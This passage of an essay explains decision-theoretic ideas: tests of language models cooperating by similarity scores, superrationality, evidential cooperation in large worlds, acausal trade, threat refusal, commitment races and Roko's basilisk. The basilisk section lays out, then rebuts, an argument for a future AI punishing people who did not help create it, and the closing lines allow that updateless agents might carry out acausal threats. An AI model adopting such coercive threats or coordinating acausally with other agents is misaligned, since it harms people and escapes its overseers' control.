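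This looks like evidential reasoning, but the models were poor at judging the evidence. When Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more at higher scores. Only two of the five models in this test, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, mostly recognised such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. EDT doesn't recommend cooperating because of a score that gives no evidence about the other player's choice. Some models also cooperated less when the same information was described as a difference instead of a similarity.

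Kundu and colleagues also calculated scores from the models' answers to real test questions and had the models play each other. Each player gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. The average payoff was 1.73 when the score measured agreement on moral questions. It was only 1.02 when the score measured agreement on a very hard exam, because the models' answers differed so much that they nearly always defected.

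The cooperating models earned more, but a causal decision theorist would give the same reply to this as to the one-boxer's argument from riches. Kundu and colleagues don't claim to settle whether cooperating is rational, and they say their account of cooperation requires accepting some evidential reasoning. They also cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably. That could be because the arguments for EDT are good, or because of what the models learned in training.

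## Cooperation and threats between agents that never interact

Kundu and colleagues gave each language model a score for how similar it was to the other player. Strangers usually have no such score and may know only that the other player is rational and faces the same problem.

### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in Scientific American in 1983 that players can have reason to cooperate even if they never interact. A superrational player assumes that the other players are superrational too, and that superrational players facing the same problem will all reach the same answer, as good mathematicians do with a sum. In a prisoner's dilemma she therefore compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and cooperates. She defects against anyone she believes to be an ordinary self-interested player.

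Agents who reason the same way may all conclude that they should randomise, each with the same probability. In one of Hofstadter's examples, a trillionaire writes to 20 people who can't communicate with each other. If exactly one of them sends him a telegram, that person gets a billion dollars. Otherwise nobody gets anything. If each sends a telegram with probability p, the chance that exactly one arrives is 20 × p × (1 − p)¹⁹, which peaks at about 0.38 when p = 1/20. Because sending a telegram can only help the sender, players who reason in the ordinary way all send one, and they all get nothing.

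The usual objection is that equal rationality doesn't entail equal choice. A problem may have more than one rational answer. Even if it has only one, two rational players would also match if they both defected. Hofstadter needs the further claim that if one player cooperated, the other would too. A causal decision theorist can reply that a player who cooperated would be making a mistake, and that the other player need not make the same one. Neal, who sides with CDT here, warns that the words "cooperate" and "defect" have moral overtones that should not affect our judgement of what is rational.

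An evidentialist can avoid the objection by treating similarity as a matter of degree. She needs only some evidence that the other player reasons about such problems the way she does, not a guarantee that rational players will choose alike.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applied superrationality to the inhabitants of distant parts of the universe. People now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The argument runs roughly as follows:

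1. The universe contains many agents who make decisions much as you do, including some whose values differ from yours.
2. If you decide to help other agents' values, that is evidence that they decide to help yours.
3. You care about what happens where they are.
4. You can estimate what they value.
5. Everyone's values do better if all these agents compromise than if each pursues only her own.
6. So you should give some weight to their values in what you do here.

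Cosmology gives some support to the claim about numbers. Several leading theories imply an infinite universe, and measurements show that the part we can observe is almost exactly flat, which is consistent with an infinite universe. The universe may still be finite, because no measurement could distinguish perfect flatness from a very slight curvature, but ECL requires only that it be very large. SIA also favours worlds with many observers, though combining it with EDT can count the same copies twice, as Beauty's bets show.

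The claim about evidence is harder to assess, because distant agents don't have the same options as you. They may not be able to help the agents who help them. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. If all three reason alike, each can describe her choice as "give or keep" and treat her own giving as evidence that the agent who could help her gives too. But this works only if the others also describe their choices this way, and nobody has shown that distant agents would.

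An agent who cares only about her own surroundings has nothing to gain from ECL, and neither do potential partners who care only about theirs. Oesterheld claims only that we can get weak evidence about what potential partners value. For example, evolution may have given many civilisations some concern for happiness and suffering, but probably not for the customs of one particular planet. His practical advice is therefore general. He recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that our descendants take part in ECL, since they should be better at working out what distant agents want.

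Agents with different values can gain from compromise when the same resources can serve both values. The researcher Richard Ngo imagines two societies, one that puts individual happiness first and another that puts close relationships first. Each could serve the other's value while giving up little of its own. To add some numbers, suppose an agent who pursues only her own value produces 10 units of it, while one who compromises produces 8 units of her own value and 8 of the other's. If everyone compromises, each pair of agents with different values produces 16 units of each value instead of 10.

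Now let there be a million other agents of each kind. Suppose that your compromising raises your credence that any given agent with your values compromises by s, and your credence that any given agent with the other values does so by d. Measured by your own values, the expected change is

−2 − 2 × 1,000,000 × s + 8 × 1,000,000 × d.

If s is 0.01, compromising gains you 19,998 units when d is 0.005 but loses you 12,002 when d is 0.001. With this many agents your own 2 units hardly matter, and compromising is better whenever d is more than a quarter of s. So very weak correlations can be enough to justify compromising, as long as your choice isn't much better evidence about agents who share your values than about agents who don't.

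DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that this condition is met. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If he is right, your decision could be evidence about millions of agents and still give you no reason to compromise. He thinks this applies to humans and early AI systems, and probably to superintelligent ones. Jim Buhler (2025), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, also denies that ECL should change which causes people work on, but says DiGiovanni makes the case better.

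Most other recent work consists of online posts. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* (2017), a list the research group has kept up to date, includes eight pieces Lukas Finnveden wrote in 2023. One is about whether our choices are analogous to those of AI systems, and another is about when an agent that follows EDT would seek evidence about correlations. The group helped develop ECL but now says the subject is not one of its research priorities.

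### Choosing a compromise

Agents who want to compromise must still settle on the same compromise without talking. Treutlein therefore treats ECL as a bargaining problem in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), although no bargaining takes place. He hopes that a solution based on simple, plausible principles could serve as a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for agents to pick it independently.

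He proves that, under certain conditions, the agents miss possible gains unless they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose Alice could give up 1 unit of her own value to produce 3 units of Bob's, while Bob could give up 1 unit of his to produce 1 unit of hers. If both did so, Alice's value would be unchanged and Bob's would rise by 2 units. Gains of this kind remain possible until Alice and Bob trade the two values off at the same rate.

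This doesn't determine the weights. Oesterheld suggested rescaling each agent's utilities so that they all have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. Treutlein gives a counterexample with two players who each get 0 if both pursue their own values. Their utilities already have the same variance, so they get equal weight. The outcome with the highest sum then gives one player 3 and the other −1, which leaves the second player worse off than if they hadn't cooperated.

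Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. In his example, Alice and Bob live in different universes, and Alice has 10 units of a resource while Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total amount the two spend on her values. Spending x units on Bob's values in one universe gives him √(2x) utility, so each extra unit there helps him less than the last.

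| | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Each spends everything on their own values** | 10 | 3.16 |
| **Each spends 1.85 on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's** | 11.3 | 3.85 |

The second row is the Nash bargaining solution. Bob gives up 3.15 of his 5 units and still gains, because the first units Alice spends on his values in her universe help him so much.

Alice and Bob know that the other exists. In the more realistic version of the model, agents are uncertain about who else is out there. If there are n agents, an agent of type t has an expected utility of

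u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ P(t′ | t) × u(t′, t).

Here u(t′, t) is what an agent of type t′ contributes to the values of type t, and P(t′ | t) is the credence an agent of type t assigns to any other given agent having type t′. When n is large, the agent's contribution to her own values in her own universe is negligible.

To see how much these credences matter, suppose there are two types with equal resources, and that utility is the square root of the resources spent in each universe. Let p be each type's credence that any other given agent belongs to the other type. The Nash bargaining solution then gives these results:

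| p | Share spent on the other type's values | Gain over no compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gain shrinks quickly because potential partners are rarer and each of them also gives less. Treutlein finds that it shrinks more slowly with logarithmic returns than with square-root returns. Doubts about correlation have a similar effect, since an agent who suspects that many others don't reason as she does can give them less weight. If she doubts agents who share her values and agents who don't equally, the best compromise stays the same, but if she mainly doubts those with different values, the effect is like lowering p.

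Treutlein's model shows that compromise can be consistent with evidential reasoning, but not that agents will reach it. He uses Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on choosing it, given beliefs that link the agents' choices. Any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, so there are many candidates. Some agents might also do better by forming a smaller group with its own compromise, and Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution doesn't always prevent this.

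### Acausal trade

In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent relies on her similarity to others, whereas in acausal trade each side models the other in enough detail to predict what it will do, and acts on that prediction. Suppose A works out that B will promote A's values only if B predicts that A will promote B's. If B has worked out the same about A, each has a reason to help the other, even if they think in very different ways. Treutlein suggests that people might manage ECL, but that only superhuman AI systems are likely to be capable of acausal trade.

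Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, point out that traders usually want to verify that their partners are cooperating, whereas participants in ECL don't. They also observe that learning a lot about a partner seems good for trade but bad for ECL, though they can't fully explain why. Part of the reason may be that once you know exactly what someone will do, your own choice is no longer evidence about it.

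Two traders who simulate each other can get stuck in the same endless loop as two programs that run each other. *Acausal normalcy* proposes that they instead write arguments about each other using results like Löb's theorem, as two FairBots do. Treutlein sees no sharp line between acausal trade and evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). To judge what your choice indicates about someone similar but not identical to you, you have to think about how she would reason, and she has to do the same about you.

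### The Evidentialist's Wager

All this would seem irrelevant to someone who thinks that CDT is probably correct. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, argue that if she is altruistic, she should usually act as EDT recommends anyway. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The opaque box contains ten doses if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. If the predictor is 99% reliable, then according to EDT

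V(one box) = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 lives.

EDT therefore favours one box by 8.8 lives, and CDT favours both boxes by 1 life. Someone with 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT who weights these margins by her credences compares 0.088 with 0.99 and takes both boxes.

Now suppose that many other people, elsewhere or in the future, face similar problems. Her choice is evidence about theirs, so it raises the stakes according to EDT. It doesn't cause their choices, so the stakes according to CDT stay the same. If taking one box makes her 1 percentage point more confident that each of the others does so, 1,025 of them are enough to tip the balance, because

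0.01 × 8.8 × (1 + 1,025 × 0.01) = 0.99.

The argument assumes that someone who is unsure which theory is correct should hedge, giving more weight to a theory when more is at stake according to it. MacAskill and colleagues support this with two cases. In the first, the opaque box may contain a million doses and the clear box contains a stick of gum, and most people would leave the gum. In the second, the clear box contains a million doses, and the opaque box contains either nothing or a million doses and a stick of gum. Taking both boxes seems right in this case, since EDT prefers one box only to get the gum. Hedging recommends both answers, which neither theory does alone.

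One objection to hedging is that you should just follow the decision theory you find most credible. Another is that if you are unsure whether to hedge, you seem to need a theory for handling that uncertainty, then another for uncertainty about that theory, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues have no solution to this regress. They argue only that if you should hedge, you should generally do what EDT recommends.

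Comparing stakes also requires a common scale. "The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good it is to save a life, so both should use the same values. A critic may object that this biases the comparison toward EDT. Suppose we compared a moral theory that values total welfare with one that values average welfare by treating them as equal in a world with one person. In any larger population, the stakes would be higher on the theory that values the total, so it would nearly always win.

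MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case in which correlation lowers the stakes for EDT. You can take only a box that may contain $20,000 for charity, or take a second box containing $10,000 for charity as well. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the money and will give whatever he gets to an "anti-charity" that cancels your donations dollar for dollar. His choice always matches yours. CDT favours taking both boxes by $10,000, but EDT favours taking one by only $4,800, half the margin without the twin. So their scale doesn't guarantee higher stakes for EDT. But they think such cases are rare, so in practice EDT still nearly always wins, as the critic complained.

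The advice would reverse if people who tend to do the opposite of what you do outnumbered those who choose as you do, because EDT itself would then recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues think this is unlikely unless you have reason to consider yourself unusual.

In an infinite universe, infinitely many people are saved whichever choice you make, so the totals don't differ. One proposed solution is to compare the expected value of each act within larger and larger regions around you. Any credence in EDT above zero is then enough for the wager to work. But this approach conflicts with the plausible principle that one world is better than another if both contain the same people, some of them are better off in the first and none is worse off. One might also question a method of hedging that lets the smallest doubt about CDT outweigh every argument for it.

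### Refusing threats

Agents who can model each other well enough to trade can also use their models to make threats. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing a blackmailer because people who would refuse rarely receive demands. Suppose a threatener demands 10 units from you and will otherwise do you 100 units of harm. If you would refuse, it gains nothing by threatening you and may use up resources carrying out the threat. Schwarz called FDT's advice insane. Whether refusing is the better policy depends on how rarely people who refuse receive threats.

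Suppose people who would yield always receive the threat, and people who would refuse receive it with probability q, perhaps because the threatener sometimes misjudges them. Those who would yield lose 10 units each and those who would refuse lose 100 × q on average, so refusing is the better policy if q is below 0.1. An updateless agent would then refuse even after receiving the threat. But this policy doesn't protect against someone who ignores predictions or would enjoy doing the harm anyway.

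It can be hard to say what counts as a threat. A neighbour who offers to stop playing loud music for $10 is threatening you if you were entitled to silence, but only making an offer if you weren't. Treutlein faces a similar difficulty in deciding what happens if the agents fail to agree. Each might pursue its own values, or each might adopt the fallback that most improves its bargaining position, even if it harms the others. He shows that the Nash bargaining solution based on such threats can leave some agents worse off than no cooperation would. He thinks coercion shouldn't matter in ECL, where nobody makes explicit threats, but he doesn't rule out that it could.

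### Commitment races

If an agent can gain by committing itself before others do, they all have a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about such commitment races in 2019. The game of chicken illustrates the problem. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | 2 | 1 |
| **You go straight** | 3 | 0 |

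If the other driver sees that you have locked your steering wheel, her best response is to swerve. But she has the same reason to lock hers first. Let p be your credence that she has already committed herself, without your having seen it, and suppose that drivers who haven't committed themselves swerve. Then

EU(commit) = 3 × (1 − p)

EU(don't commit) = p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − p,

and committing is better if p is below 0.5. If every driver commits with probability 0.5, a quarter of all meetings end in a crash and the average payoff is 1.5, although drivers who never commit themselves get 2.

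Agents that predict each other can respond to a commitment without observing it, so a race to commit first may begin before they meet. If an agent that is still thinking works out that another has already committed itself, its best response may be to give way. It might therefore do better to commit itself before it has thought much, but that is also when it is most likely to choose a bad commitment. A policy of never giving way to such commitments would remove the incentive to make them, but two agents with this policy could still end up in conflict if they disagreed about which demands were fair.

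Similarity removes much of the danger. If the two drivers are exact copies and know it, each can see that if they lock the wheel, the other will too, which gives a payoff of 0. This may help explain why Nguyen and Aldred find that the idea of a commitment race makes little sense within ECL.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known supposed example of an acausal threat comes from a post that Roko Mijic published on LessWrong in July 2010. Readers later named it Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with its gaze. The argument goes:

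1. A future superintelligent AI that is otherwise benevolent would prefer to have come into existence sooner.
2. Some people alive today could help to bring this about, and can foresee that the AI might punish those who knew this and didn't help.
3. If they expect this punishment, they will help.
4. So the AI has a reason to adopt a policy of punishing them, even though it can't affect the past.
5. So anyone who has heard this argument should help to build the AI.

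According to a later account by Rob Bensinger, Roko meant this as an argument against building such an AI. Yudkowsky, who had founded the site, rejected the argument but deleted the post and banned discussion of it for five years. Roko had mentioned someone who had nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky also worried that some other version might work. The ban drew far more attention to the argument.

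One of Yudkowsky's objections is that once the AI exists, it has nothing to gain by punishing anyone. This objection is decisive if the AI follows CDT, but weaker if the AI is updateless, because it might then punish people even at a loss to itself, for the same reason that it would pay in counterfactual mugging.

His other main objection doesn't depend on the AI's decision theory. The threat works only if people's present expectations about the AI depend on what it will actually do. A predictor who has examined your reasoning can meet this condition, but nobody today can model a future superintelligence in that much detail. People who fear the basilisk would fear it just as much if the AI were never going to punish anyone, so carrying out the punishment wouldn't have made them any more likely to help.

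Anyone who still feels threatened can refuse to respond, since the AI gains nothing from a policy of punishing people who won't give in. The basilisk argument also resembles Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible punishment for disbelief is infinite. Both have the same weakness, because one can just as easily imagine the opposite punishment. An AI might punish people who did help to build the basilisk, and there is no evident reason to think either AI more likely.

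These replies don't rule out acausal threats between agents that can model each other accurately. An updateless agent might have reason to carry out such a threat if its target could foresee this and would give in.
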